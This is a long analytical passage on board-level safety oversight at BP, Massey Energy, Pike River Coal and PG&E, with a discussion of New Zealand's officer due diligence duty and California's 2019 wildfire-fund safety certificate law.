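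SEEAC directly influenced executive pay by judging the safety performance that counted towards bonuses. It rated safety "satisfactory" for 2008. According to BP's annual report for that year, safety made up about a fifth of an executive director's target bonus in 2008 but only 15 per cent of the chief executive's bonus for 2009. Half of Inglis's 2009 bonus depended on the results of his own business, so the company-wide safety score determined only about 7.5 per cent of the total, although the half tied to his business may also have included safety goals.

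This was a decision for the remuneration committee, not SEEAC. But McKillop sat on both committees in 2008, so at least one director was well placed to object.

BP's new safety rules were also slow to reach the people drilling the well. After Texas City, the company developed an operating management system, a common set of rules for running its sites safely. SEEAC received progress reports on the system, and 47 of the 54 exploration and production sites had adopted it by the end of 2009. The CSB found that the related safety practices were not effectively applied at Macondo, and that BP had not carried out its major accident risk process there.

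Someone in BP's drilling business had seen part of the problem by May 2008, when a presentation to drilling leaders proposed specifying in detail which risks and safety barriers BP would manage and which its contractors would. BP did not carry out the proposal. A committee that tracked the new system by counting the sites that had adopted it would have been unlikely to discover this, because such a count can easily miss a rig owned by a contractor.

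Transocean's board also had a health, safety and environment committee. In 2010, when the company lost the Deepwater Horizon rig and 11 people died on it, that committee met once and the audit committee met 17 times. Safety made up 20 per cent of Transocean's bonus formula, measured mostly by injuries and dropped objects. By those measures 2010 was the company's best year ever for safety, and it paid bonuses accordingly. Its chief executive later apologised for the bonuses. Transocean has since added serious process safety events to the formula.

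### What the investigators said about the board

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. Rusch quotes its main conclusions in *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*. The commission traced the blowout to "a series of identifiable mistakes" made by BP, Transocean, and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement. It thought these mistakes cast doubt on the safety culture of the whole industry. It called for an independent offshore safety regulator and for an industry body that would set standards and inspect its own members.

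The commission said little about directors. The Belfer Center's *How BP Commission Dropped Ball* says it ignored the role of BP's board and senior leaders, and the center's *We May Never Know* extends that criticism to the other inquiries published by then. Shareholders brought derivative suits against directors and officers, alleging, among other things, that BP had failed to carry out governance changes it had agreed to in an earlier suit over an oil spill in Alaska.

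The criticism seems fair. The commission could explain in detail why the crew misread a pressure test, but it did not ask what the board knew about drilling, so it could not say whether better oversight would have made a difference.

In 2016, the CSB pointed out that BP had still not appointed the director the agency requested in 2007 when the blowout happened. It also argued that directors without industry experience depend on the company's employees to tell them what is missing from a report. But it said only that it was legitimate to ask whether a director with drilling experience could have improved the board's oversight of Macondo.

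Much of the paper's evidence about the board came from BP's reports to shareholders, which don't record what directors asked in meetings or how managers answered. The paper therefore gives better evidence of what the committee lacked than of how its members behaved.

The Macondo report, dated 17 April 2016, refers to BP's "resistance" to the request for a director. Less than six weeks later, the CSB closed that request as acceptably met by other means. The two positions are compatible, since the report concerns the board of 2010 and the closure concerns the board of 2016. But the closure notice does not mention that BP had a major disaster while the request was still open.

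This time the CSB asked nothing of BP's board. Its recommendations on governance went to three other organisations:

- It asked the American Petroleum Institute to add directors' responsibilities for major accident risk to its offshore safety standard.
- It asked the US Department of the Interior to write guidance for boards and executives on preventing major accidents.
- It asked the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which writes reporting standards for companies, to recommend that oil companies disclose more leading and lagging indicators.

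The request to the Interior Department failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) closed it in November 2017, classifying the department's action as unacceptable, and later published its own guidance for boards. According to the CSB, the accounting board updated its standards in late 2018. Companies could still choose to leave drilling expertise off their boards.

### Hopkins on what BP learned

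Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, wrote *Failure to Learn* about Texas City and *Disastrous Decisions* about the blowout. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) also points to his working paper "Why safety cultures don't work".

Hopkins thinks what an organisation centralises shows what it cares about. Engineers Ireland's *Texas City refinery explosion* gives his example of McDonald's, which centralises quality control because it wants every customer to have the same experience. Before the Texas City explosion, BP's head office kept close control of financial performance but left process safety to the individual sites.

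By that test, BP had learned something by 2010. It had a central safety and operations department, common engineering standards and an audit team. But a central department may write standards and still lack the power to stop a local manager who is behind schedule. BP gave its safety staff much stronger powers to intervene only after the blowout.

Hopkins also argued that BP had carried the practice of counting losses of containment from refining into drilling without adapting it. The count makes sense in a refinery, where small leaks are fairly common and can precede large ones. In drilling, the more useful precursor is the kick, which a crew can bring under control before anything escapes. A drilling business could therefore report very few losses of containment while coming close to a blowout several times a year. The Maroon Book did not include kicks, which fits this argument well.

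His other example is a tour of the Deepwater Horizon by BP and Transocean executives on the day of the blowout. They paid attention to hazards they understood, such as slips and worn harnesses, and did not look closely into the pressure test that was confusing the crew at the time. SEEAC had found its own site visits valuable and wanted more of them. Such visits probably do help, but the executives missed the evidence even though they were on the rig and close to it.

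### Changes after the blowout

BP's shares lost over 48 per cent of their value in about two months, and in 2015 the company agreed to an $18.7 billion settlement with the US government. Bob Dudley replaced Hayward as chief executive in October 2010. Some of the reforms that followed came from the board, others from executives and others from a criminal court.

In November 2010 the board appointed Frank Bowman, the nuclear navy admiral who had served on the Baker panel, and he joined SEEAC. Of the board's changes, this one most resembles what the CSB had wanted. Bowman knew from the panel's work what had gone wrong at BP's refineries, but he was not a driller, so the committee still had to learn about wells from others.

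In 2012 the board also appointed Carl Sandlin as an independent expert to check how BP was carrying out the 26 recommendations of its own investigation into the blowout. His role in drilling was close to Wilson's in refining, but it began two years after the accident. Both jobs centred on a fixed list of recommendations drawn from a past disaster, so either expert might miss the next disaster if it began elsewhere in the company.

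BP's executives created the new safety and operational risk department. The company announced it in September 2010, as Dudley prepared to take over, and gave it staff in the operating businesses and the authority to intervene in technical work. This was probably the most important change for daily operations, because its engineers could stop an unsafe job in progress, unlike a committee that met every six or seven weeks. Dudley also ordered a review to bring pay into line with the company's safety goals.

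In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, including 11 counts over the deaths, and to pay $4 billion. The plea agreement required two monitors, one for process safety in BP's deepwater drilling in the Gulf and one for ethics, each for up to four years. BP had to accept these monitors, whereas it could have chosen to do without Wilson or Sandlin once their terms ended.

BP told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that it had "taken concrete steps to further enhance safety and risk management" (*BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill*). The CSB found that BP's annual reports for 2011 to 2014 gave considerably more information on major hazards than the earlier ones.

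The usual measure of BP's safety record after the blowout is its number of Tier 1 process safety events. A Tier 1 event is an unplanned release of material from a tank, pipe or other container that either exceeds a set quantity or has serious consequences, such as a significant injury or a costly fire. BP reported more than 70 in each of 2010 and 2011. By 2013 the number was about 20, and it stayed between roughly 15 and 30 a year for the rest of the decade.

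A fall of that size probably reflects some real improvement. But BP sold many oil fields and other assets to pay for the spill, including the Texas City refinery, and a company with fewer pipes and tanks will have fewer leaks. The count is also a poor measure of blowout risk, because a disaster like Macondo adds one to the total, the same as a leak just over the threshold, and a kick that the crew controls adds nothing.

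Even if the whole fall were real, it would be unclear how much of it was due to the board, because the new department, the monitors from the criminal case, tighter federal rules and the memory of nearly losing the company were all pushing the figure down at the same time.

SEEAC outlasted most of these measures. According to BP's annual report, its members in 2017 included Melody Meyer, a former Chevron executive who had run oil and gas production across Asia. BP later renamed it the safety and sustainability committee, and it continued under that name into the 2020s.

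### Was it a fair test?

One obvious reading of the blowout is that BP's board safety committee and independent expert failed. Another is that the accident shows nothing about whether they worked, because BP had set them up to deal with refineries and the blowout happened on a drilling rig.

The second reading is right about Wilson, whom it would be unreasonable to blame for a well in the Gulf of Mexico.

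It does not excuse SEEAC, whose written task was to oversee all of BP's significant non-financial risks, plainly including a deepwater blowout. Nothing in the committee's terms prevented it from visiting a rig, asking for the number of kicks or hiring a drilling expert, and it had unrestricted access to outside advice. Its focus was narrow because of how the directors spent their time and whom they invited to meetings.

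The first reading also needs qualifying, because the mistakes on the rig happened over a few hours and no committee in London could have corrected them. SEEAC could have influenced the conditions in which people made them, such as the cost targets, the gaps in the indicators and the slow spread of the new safety system to contractors' rigs. Fixing all of these would have made a blowout less likely, but the crew might still have misread the test.

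For that reason, the documents are better evidence against the committee than the accident is. Even if the crew had noticed the flow in time and nobody had been hurt, BP's safety report for the Gulf would still have had three rows without numbers, and the safety committee's published agendas for three years still wouldn't have mentioned drilling.

Comparing BP's refining and drilling businesses gives only weak evidence that a board committee's attention improves safety. The committee gave most of its attention to refining, which reported a 90 per cent fall in major incidents, and little to drilling, where the blowout occurred. That is the pattern one would expect if the committee's attention helped, but refining also had OSHA's inspections and penalties and a great deal of new spending, which may explain the improvement.

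The blowout is strong evidence against relying on a safety committee to work out on its own where the next disaster might come from. BP's directors concentrated on the hazard that had already killed people. An expert on that hazard helped them, but they had no comparable source of advice on other hazards.

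## Massey Energy and Pike River: safety committees in place before the explosions

BP's safety committee had to oversee refineries, pipelines, tankers and wells, and it hardly looked at the wells. Directors of an underground coal company have an easier problem, because the industry has long known what kills large numbers of miners at once. Coal seams give off methane, which can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15 per cent of the air, so a mine needs enough fresh air to dilute the gas and carry it away. If methane ignites, the blast can throw coal dust into the air, and the burning dust can spread the explosion through miles of tunnel. Miners coat the tunnels with crushed limestone, known as rock dust, to keep coal dust from spreading an explosion.

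On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. On 19 November the same year, another explosion killed 29 men at Pike River Coal's mine in New Zealand. Each company's board already had a committee responsible for safety. Massey's directors heard about safety violations for years and left the chief executive in charge, while Pike River's directors heard very little about safety and seldom asked.

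### How Massey got its committee

Don Blankenship ran Massey, the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States, from November 2000 to December 2010. Much of the evidence about his board comes from a dispute over the company's sale after the explosion. Leo Strine, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, had to decide whether to block the sale. His opinion, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), set out the facts he thought a trial would probably establish. He wrote it within days of the last filings, and the case never went to trial.

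In 2007 shareholders brought a derivative suit in West Virginia, accusing Blankenship and the other directors of failing to make Massey obey mine safety and environmental laws. A settlement in June 2008 required the board to form a Safety and Environmental Committee, which had to report to the full board every quarter on whether the company was complying with mine safety law.

This was a better arrangement than BP's board had before Texas City. The reports were quarterly instead of annual, and directors did not have to rely only on managers for information on compliance. Inspectors from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) cite mines for the violations they find, so a director who distrusted management's account could read the citations.

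The directors had other warnings. In 2007 a jury awarded $2 million to a former Massey safety inspector, who said the company had fired him for reporting violations to MSHA. In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to criminal charges, including a felony count of wilfully violating safety standards, over a fire that had killed two miners at its Aracoma mine. It also paid $20 million to settle a federal suit over 4,500 alleged violations of its water permits.

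### More reports and more violations

MSHA cited Massey more often every year from 2005 to 2009. In 2009, the committee's first full year, the agency issued 10,653 citations and orders, a record for the company. The board took some action, including commissioning a "Hazard Elimination Program" to find and fix problem areas.

The independent directors also attributed the rising number of citations to stepped-up MSHA enforcement across the industry, so the increase did not necessarily mean the mines were more dangerous. Massey's violations per day of inspection were slightly above the industry average in 2008 and slightly below it in 2009. This is a reasonable defence of the company as a whole, because a rate is a fairer measure than a raw count when inspections increase.

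But a company average reveals little about any one mine, just as BP's totals had revealed little about any one refinery. At Upper Big Branch in 2009, MSHA issued 48 withdrawal orders, which remove miners because of repeated serious violations. That was nearly 19 times the national rate. Federal and state inspectors cited the mine every month that year for failing to follow its ventilation plan. Massey's directors would have found Upper Big Branch hard to miss in a table of withdrawal orders for each mine.

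Joe Manchin, then governor of West Virginia, commissioned an independent investigation led by Davitt McAteer, a former head of MSHA. McAteer's panel concluded in May 2011 that the explosion was preventable and that three basic safeguards had failed: the ventilation, the rock dust, and the water sprays that put out small fires on mining machines. MSHA tested 1,803 dust samples from the mine after the explosion and found that 79 per cent did not meet federal rules.

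The panel found that a single two-man crew did the rock dusting for the entire mine, part-time and with faulty equipment. It thought a mine of that size could justify a dedicated crew on at least two shifts a day. That would have meant a few more workers, a trivial cost for a company with more than 7,000 employees. Massey's managers cited measures such as reflective clothing as proof that they cared about safety, but such clothing only makes miners easier to see and does nothing to control methane or coal dust.

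### Blankenship and the directors

In October 2005 Blankenship told the superintendents of Massey's underground mines to ignore any instruction to do anything other than "run coal". He gave the example of building overcasts, which are part of a mine's ventilation and carry one air current across another. Days later he wrote that he had not meant to put profit before safety. Strine thought managers could still reasonably conclude that they should not question that priority if they wanted to get ahead at Massey.

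Blankenship made large and small decisions about individual mines, including how they complied with safety rules. He believed the miners' union had taken control of MSHA and was using it against Massey's non-union mines, which gave the directors a reason to discount the citations. Bobby Inman, the lead independent director, agreed that the agency was pro-union and focused on those mines. A director who thinks this will treat a rise in violations as evidence of the inspectors' bias, so another quarterly report of rising violations is unlikely to change his mind.

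After the explosion, the board at first let Blankenship speak for the company. He told a Senate subcommittee that Massey's number of deaths was average for its size. In August 2010 the board appointed two new independent directors to a committee that would review Massey's management and practices. By November the two had told the other directors that safety procedures across the company's mines were inadequate and that they were worried about keeping Blankenship as chief executive.

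The independent directors then unanimously told him to stop attacking MSHA in public. He complained about constraints on how he ran the company, and Inman suggested he consider retiring. He left on 3 December with about $12 million in severance.

The directors could therefore remove a dominant chief executive when they wanted to. They did so eight months after 29 people died, and their main concern seems to have been the company's reputation with regulators and investors. They also postponed the new directors' proposal for an expert safety panel, apparently because it might discourage buyers.

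Strine noticed that the directors distrusted management's financial forecasts because Massey had almost never met its targets, yet they had kept the same managers for years. He thought this gave some support to the shareholders' claim that the board had been "under Blankenship's thumb".

In December 2015 a federal jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of more serious charges. A judge sentenced him to a year in prison and fined him $250,000. The jury did not have to decide whether he had caused the explosion.

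### The claims against Massey's directors

Shareholders sued the directors again after the explosion, this time for breaching their oversight duty. Strine thought the claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss, because there was enough evidence to infer that the independent directors had followed oversight procedures without making a real effort. He wrote that a company with a record of breaking the law could not rely on "the appearance of compliance" at that stage of a case.

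Winning at trial would have been much harder. The shareholders would have had to prove that directors knew they were failing in their duty, and Strine pointed out that independent directors have less reason than managers to put profit ahead of the law.

He declined to block the sale to Alpha Natural Resources, a mining company with a good safety reputation. The sale may have been the board's most useful decision for safety, though the directors chose it mainly to recover the most value for shareholders. It also ended the lawsuit, because shareholders who give up their shares in a merger usually lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims on that ground in 2017, in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. Later cases, including the one against Boeing's directors, tested the oversight duty more fully, but no court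 ever decided whether Massey's directors had acted in good faith.

### Pike River's committee stops meeting

Pike River Coal opened its mine on the west coast of New Zealand's South Island in November 2008 and soon fell far behind schedule. The company had told investors to expect more than a million tonnes of coal in 2009. By the time of the explosion it had sold about 42,000 tonnes in total and was raising money for the third time that year.

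The Pike River Royal Commission reported in 2012. Its chapter *Organisational structure* describes the company's board. At the time of the explosion the board had six directors, all non-executive, and apparently none had experience of underground coal mining. The chairman, John Dow, had spent his career in metal mining, where methane is not normally a hazard. He also chaired the health, safety and environment committee. Its only other member was Raymond Meyer, a mechanical engineer who also sat on the audit and remuneration committees.

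The safety committee was supposed to meet every six months. It had not met for 13 months when the mine exploded, and it had no meetings scheduled for 2011. Dow explained that the whole board had been taking more interest in safety.

Pike River's board safety committee had not met for about eleven months when the company filed a governance statement with the New Zealand stock exchange in September 2010. The statement described the committee, mentioned its members' "mining and engineering experience" and assured investors that the company had "a strong safety culture".

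### What the directors asked about methane

The full board met every month and received a report from the mine with a section on safety, which mainly covered injury rates and working time lost to accidents. Dow was comfortable with this information, but the commission found that the board had apparently received nothing to show that the gas monitoring and ventilation worked.

The directors came closest to asking on 15 November 2010, four days before the explosion, when Douglas White, the mine's general manager, attended his first board meeting and answered questions about safety systems. According to Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster*, he told them that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem.

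The directors had not seen the mine's records, which gave good reason to doubt that answer. Over five days in October, methane had exceeded 5 per cent of the air six times. The commission questioned Dow about these readings and several other warnings.

| Warning | Main finding | Dow's response |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance audit, February to April 2010 | Serious problems with systems critical to safety | Asked the consultant how it had gone, but not for his reports |
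| Dangerous recirculation of air, June 2010 | A mine official blamed poor ventilation, supervision, engineering and maintenance | Left it to managers to follow up |
| Risk survey for the company's insurers, July 2010 | A methane explosion was "possible", and important risk assessments were missing | Knew of the survey but had not read the report |
| Methane readings, October 2010 | Above 5 per cent six times in five days | Expected managers to tell the board at its next meeting |

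Dow was also unaware of comments in two reports on the danger of an outburst, a sudden and violent release of gas and coal. One report described the subject as "still of great concern", according to International Coal News. Dow did not know whether an earlier report that covered gas drainage, from August 2009, ever reached the safety committee.

The legal compliance audit is the most revealing of these cases because Dow helped bring it about. In August 2009, a colleague told him of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow spoke to David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant, who recommended the audit. Stewart found serious problems, but Dow let the reports go only to management, and even the mine's health and safety manager did not see them.

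The safety committee recommended outside audits of the mine's safety systems but did not insist when executives wanted to wait until the systems had settled in.

Dow compared governance and management to "church and state". He thought managers had plenty of chances to bring him their concerns, including at company dinners and barbecues. The commission rejected the comparison because managers work under authority that the board has delegated to them. It concluded that Dow generally assumed things were under control unless somebody told him otherwise.

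The commission thought the directors should have made sure risks were properly assessed throughout the company, learned what a good safety system looks like, regularly commissioned independent audits and advice, and held management "strictly and continuously to account". Directors can do almost all of this without experience in coal mining, and they didn't need such experience to read a report they already knew about.

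Mining experience on the board would still have helped. The mine's main ventilation fan was underground, apparently a first for any coal mine in the world, and the workers had no suitable second way out in an emergency. A director who had run an underground coal mine would probably have asked about both, and the board had been looking for new directors with that background.

The directors held the chief executive, Gordon Ward, to account over coal output but not over methane. In August 2010 a major shareholder told Dow that it had lost confidence in Ward. Ward resigned within three weeks, and Dow told the board that the company had "consistently overpromised and under delivered".

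Pike River needed revenue from coal to stay in business, and the board might have bankrupted the company by stopping mining until the ventilation and gas monitoring were ready. This helps explain why the directors preferred reassurance to questions about methane. It also made independent advice more important, because the managers who reassured them were under the same pressure to produce coal.

### What would have helped at each company

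An independent monitor would probably have made more difference at Pike River than at Massey. Outside experts had already visited the New Zealand mine and described many of its problems in writing, but their reports went to management rather than the board. Those reports would have given the directors most of what they needed to start asking questions.

Massey's directors already had outside evidence from federal inspectors and the company's own guilty plea. Another expert would have told them much the same thing, and Blankenship would presumably have dismissed it for similar reasons. The directors needed to be willing to overrule or replace him before the explosion. A director with mining expertise might have argued for doing so, but would have needed the other directors' support.

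A count of meetings would have revealed the problem with Pike River's safety committee, but a committee that reported every quarter, as Massey's was required to, would have passed the same check. Finding the problem at Massey would have required evidence of how the directors responded to the reports.

### New Zealand's due diligence duty

Before 2015, New Zealand's safety law placed no specific duty on individual directors to keep workers safe. Prosecutors could charge a director only for directing, authorising, agreeing to, acquiescing in or taking part in an offence by the company. A director who knew little about the mine was therefore fairly safe from prosecution.

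One of the commission's 16 recommendations was to give directors more responsibility for health and safety (RNZ, 2012). New Zealand's Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act 2015. The Act gave every "officer" of a business a personal legal duty to exercise due diligence so that the business meets its safety obligations, while Britain still relied on voluntary guidance that boards should name a safety director. Officers include directors, partners and others with significant influence over the business, such as chief executives.

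Section 44 of the Act sets out what due diligence includes. An officer must take reasonable steps to:

- keep their knowledge of health and safety up to date;
- understand the business's operations and their hazards;
- ensure that the business has and uses suitable resources and processes to control the risks;
- ensure that it has processes for receiving information about incidents and hazards and responding in time;
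- ensure that it has and follows processes for meeting its legal duties;
- verify that these resources and processes exist and that people use them.

The last step deals most directly with what went wrong at Pike River. This duty would have required Dow to check, rather than rely on managers to bring him bad news.

The standard is also stricter than Delaware's. A New Zealand court asks whether the officer showed the care, diligence and skill of a reasonable officer in the same circumstances, not whether they acted in bad faith. Inman's belief that MSHA was biased could have been a good defence in Delaware if he sincerely held it. A New Zealand court would have asked whether a reasonable director would have relied on that belief after a criminal conviction and more than 10,000 citations in a year. Selling the company would not end the case, because a regulator brings it.

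### How courts have applied the duty

The leading case concerns Tony Gibson, the former chief executive of Ports of Auckland. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, who was securing containers on a ship. The company pleaded guilty to two charges and was fined $561,000. Gibson contested his charge, and after a seven-week trial a judge found him guilty in 2024 of failing to exercise due diligence. *Gibson v Maritime NZ officer due diligence conviction upheld by High Court*, by the law firm Russell McVeagh, describes this as the first conviction under section 44 of a director or executive of a large New Zealand company.

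The court accepted that Gibson had taken many positive steps on safety. But he knew that handling loads was a critical risk, and a death at the port in 2018 had put him on notice that some workers were not following the rules. The port's instructions about keeping away from working cranes were confusing and inconsistent, and its monitoring was too weak to detect workers breaking the rule, especially at night. The judge found that a reasonable chief executive would have done more to fix these problems.

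Gibson argued on appeal, among other things, that the trial had made him a proxy for the company's failings. The High Court rejected his appeal on 31 March 2026 and upheld a fine of $130,000 and costs of $60,000, according to the Courts of New Zealand's official summary, *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand* (2026). Russell McVeagh concluded that officers can rely on advisers but must challenge their advice when necessary, and must know that safety systems work in practice.

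That is close to what the commission wanted from Pike River's board, but Gibson was a full-time chief executive. A part-time director who attends a monthly meeting is less likely to notice that night-shift workers are standing too near a crane. The Institute of Directors' *Health and safety reform key implications for directors and officers* cites another case in which the court observed that directors of large companies may mainly oversee, while those of small businesses often do hands-on work as well.

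In 2023 a judge also dismissed due diligence charges against three directors of Whakaari Management, which licensed tours of a volcanic island where an eruption had killed 22 people in 2019. The prosecution had too little evidence of what each director had done or failed to do. Researchers face the same difficulty, because they can't tell from a company's failure what happened in its boardroom.

The convictions show that New Zealand can punish an officer after a death, but not that the duty prevents deaths. The duty was already in force when workers died at the port in 2018 and 2020, though two deaths at one company are weak evidence about its effect.

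### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 New Zealand amended the Act, with most changes due to take effect on 1 April 2027. The amended Act limits an officer's due diligence duty to their governance role and excludes any separate operational work they do for the business. Anderson Lloyd's *Health and Safety at Work Amendment Act 2026* links the change to earlier cases, including Gibson's, that showed how hard the two roles are to separate.

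Official descriptions of the change differ. The New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026) calls directors' duties "clearer", while *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026), from the safety regulator WorkSafe New Zealand, calls them "narrower".

If courts take governance to mean approving policies and receiving reports, Dow's distinction between church and state could return in a new form. But PlaceMakers' *HSWA changes coming*, a construction trade magazine article, lists verifying that a business uses its safety resources and processes among an officer's governance functions. If courts read the law that way, a director who never asks whether the gas monitoring works would still be exposed to liability.

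The amendment also requires businesses to put "critical risks" first, and limits the core duties of businesses with fewer than 20 workers to these risks. The law firm Simpson Grierson's *Health and safety reform becomes law* explains that whether a risk is critical depends on how serious the harm would be, not on how likely it is. Mining counts automatically. This would have been a better set of priorities for a board like Pike River's, which received injury rates but heard little about explosions.

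Critics worried mainly about the risks that would get less attention under the bill. The national union federation, NZCTU (2026), named violence, stress, fatigue, and muscle and joint injuries. Sonya Rockhouse and Anna Osborne, who campaign on behalf of Pike River families, co-sponsored the federation's petition against the bill, and it gathered more than 12,000 signatures in two weeks. The New Zealand Institute of Safety Management's *Time to scrap the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026) argued that the changes would increase both harm and red tape.

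The opposition Labour Party promised to repeal the amendment if it won the November 2026 general election. New Zealand First, which had supported the bill in Parliament, wanted to revisit parts of it and had pushed its start date back until after the election.

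## California's electric utilities: safety experience on the board required by law

In 2019 California gave its electric utilities a financial reason to put people with safety experience on their boards before anything goes wrong, whereas New Zealand enforces its due diligence duty by prosecuting officers afterwards. A utility receives a yearly certificate if it has a board safety committee with such members and meets several other conditions. The certificate can save the utility billions of dollars after a wildfire.

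The law grew out of the record of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. PG&E's board had already had a safety committee for almost seven years when one of the company's power lines started the deadliest wildfire in the state's history.

### San Bruno and the first committee

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline 30 inches across ruptured under a street in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. PG&E had installed the pipe in 1956. Its welds were defective, and the company's records wrongly listed it as seamless, according to KTVU's *CPUC orders PG&E to implement 60 safety improvement recommendations*.

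NorthStar Consulting Group's *Assessment of Pacific Gas and Electric Corporation and Pacific Gas and Electric* (2017) gives the best account of what the board did next. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, commissioned it as part of an investigation into PG&E's safety culture. The consultants interviewed 11 directors, read board minutes and sat in on committee meetings, so they had much better access to the board than the Baker panel had to BP's.

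Before the explosion, PG&E's audit committees handled safety, and they had received some warnings about gas. Employees raised problems with the distribution system at the 2007 shareholders' meeting. In 2008 the audit committee had outside lawyers investigate how the company maintained that system, and asked managers to compare PG&E's gas safety with other companies'. The comparison ended the following February without any conclusions. The directors could not have predicted San Bruno from these warnings, which concerned the smaller pipes that serve homes and businesses, not large transmission lines like the one that ruptured, but they could have asked for a better comparison.

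Two months after the explosion, the board set up a temporary committee to review it, and in December 2011 it created a permanent Nuclear, Operations and Safety Committee. Such committees were unusual at the time. In a survey the directors reviewed, fewer than 7 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a board committee for safety, risk, the environment or something similar. Edison International and Sempra Energy, the owners of California's two other big electric utilities, had no such committee.

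NorthStar Consulting Group thought the new committee had focused managers' attention on safety. The board also approved spending on a pipeline safety programme before regulators had agreed that customers would pay for it, so shareholders might have had to. That approval is better evidence that directors used their power than the creation of a committee is. But the programme came from management, and the consultants found that directors still saw their job as approving what managers brought them instead of leading the effort.

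### What the consultants said about the directors

The board was slower to change its membership. Eight of the ten independent directors who served before San Bruno were still on the board at the end of 2016.

In late 2010 a member of the nominating committee pointed out that nobody on the board had experience of gas transmission and distribution. A few months later the committee began assessing candidates with a table of skills. The table was meant to reveal gaps in the board's knowledge, but it had only a general category for the energy industry and no separate one for gas, the gap the committee already knew about. It therefore did not show that one candidate had significant experience with high-pressure gas. The board did not appoint him, although he may have been unsuitable for other reasons.

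Between 2012 and 2015, PG&E added three directors with careers in utilities. One of them, Anne Shen Smith, had been vice-president for environment and safety at Southern California Gas. But PG&E did not include safety among the 18 kinds of experience it used to describe its directors to shareholders. In 2016, it searched for another director and chose Eric Mullins, whose background was in energy finance.

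NorthStar Consulting Group recommended that PG&E add safety experience to the qualifications for independent directors and recruit some directors who had it, perhaps from another industry such as aviation. The consultants rated this a high priority that would be cheap and easy to carry out.

They found dozens of safety initiatives at PG&E but no overall plan. Safety culture was better established in gas operations and power generation than in electricity transmission and distribution. As at BP, the business with the most recent disaster had made faster progress on safety. In January 2017 a federal court sentenced PG&E for crimes connected with San Bruno and ordered an independent monitor as part of the sentence. The monitor's safety work also began with gas pipelines.

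PG&E told the consultants that a board committee was already reviewing wildfire as one of the company's largest individual risks at the time of the San Bruno explosion.

### Wildfires, bankruptcy and a new board

In October 2017 a series of wildfires killed 44 people in northern California. The CPUC investigated 17 fires that involved PG&E's equipment. State fire investigators traced the Tubbs fire, which killed 22 of the 44, to a private electrical system rather than PG&E's equipment.

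In November 2018 a decades-old PG&E transmission line started the Camp fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

Three weeks after the Camp fire began, the CPUC ordered PG&E to carry out NorthStar's recommendations, which were by then a year and a half old. The following month, the commission opened a new phase of its investigation to examine the company's governance, according to the CPUC's *PG&E Safety Culture Investigation*.

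PG&E named ten new directors in April 2019 and a new chief executive, Bill Johnson, who had run the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority. According to Insurance Journal (2019), CPUC commissioners objected that most of the new board seemed to have little experience building safety programmes. Richard Kelly, who had joined the board in 2013, replied that the company needed directors with financial skills to get it out of bankruptcy.

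He was right that a bankrupt utility needs such people, but the exchange took place more than eight years after San Bruno and two years after consultants had said the missing expertise was easy to find. Board seats are limited, and PG&E always seemed to have a more urgent use for them. The company replaced most of its directors again when it left bankruptcy in 2020.

### How the 2019 law works

Under a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility can be liable for all the property damage from a fire its equipment starts, even if it was not negligent. After PG&E's bankruptcy, lawmakers worried that one bad fire could bankrupt any of the other utilities. In July 2019 they passed Assembly Bill 1054, which created a fund of about $21 billion to pay victims' claims. Utility customers and shareholders split the cost.

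The law connects the fund to safety through the yearly certificate:

1. The utility documents that it has met seven conditions, and the state issues a certificate for 12 months.
2. If the utility's equipment then starts a large fire, insurance that customers pay for covers the first $1 billion of damage and the fund covers the rest.
3. The CPUC reviews whether the utility acted reasonably. If the utility held a certificate, the commission presumes that it did, and anyone who disagrees has to produce evidence against it.
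4. A utility that acted reasonably repays nothing. One that did not must repay the fund, but only up to a cap.

A utility loses the cap if it lacks a valid certificate or showed conscious or wilful disregard for safety, according to *Landmark Legislation Creates New Wildfire Fund and Overhauls California's Approach*, a summary by the law firm Nossaman.

Suppose a fire causes $10 billion of damage, the fund pays $9 billion of it, and the utility's cap is $4 billion. If the utility has a certificate, it is presumed to have acted reasonably, and it repays $4 billion if the review goes against it. Without a certificate, it has to prove that it acted reasonably and could owe the whole $9 billion.

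Section 8389 of the California Public Utilities Code makes it a condition that the utility's board have a safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience". Among the other conditions, the utility must be carrying out an approved wildfire plan, set executive pay in a way that promotes safety, and agree to implement the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment. A director must also report to regulators on safety.

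The CSB asked BP for a single director with expertise in refining and process safety. California's statute went further in one respect, because it covers every member of the committee, but it is less specific about the field because it leaves "relevant" undefined. PG&E already had a safety committee, so the condition could change only who sat on it and what it had to report.

### What counts as relevant experience

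The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) now issues the certificates. Energy Safety's *Public Comment Period for and Notice of Public Meeting to Discuss Adoption* (2024) accompanied draft guidelines on how utilities should apply, and the office adopted guidelines that August.

Under the draft, a utility must submit a CV for each committee member, summarize the member's education and experience in safety, and explain the committee's role in company decisions. Energy Safety did not propose a minimum number of years of experience, a required qualification or a particular field.

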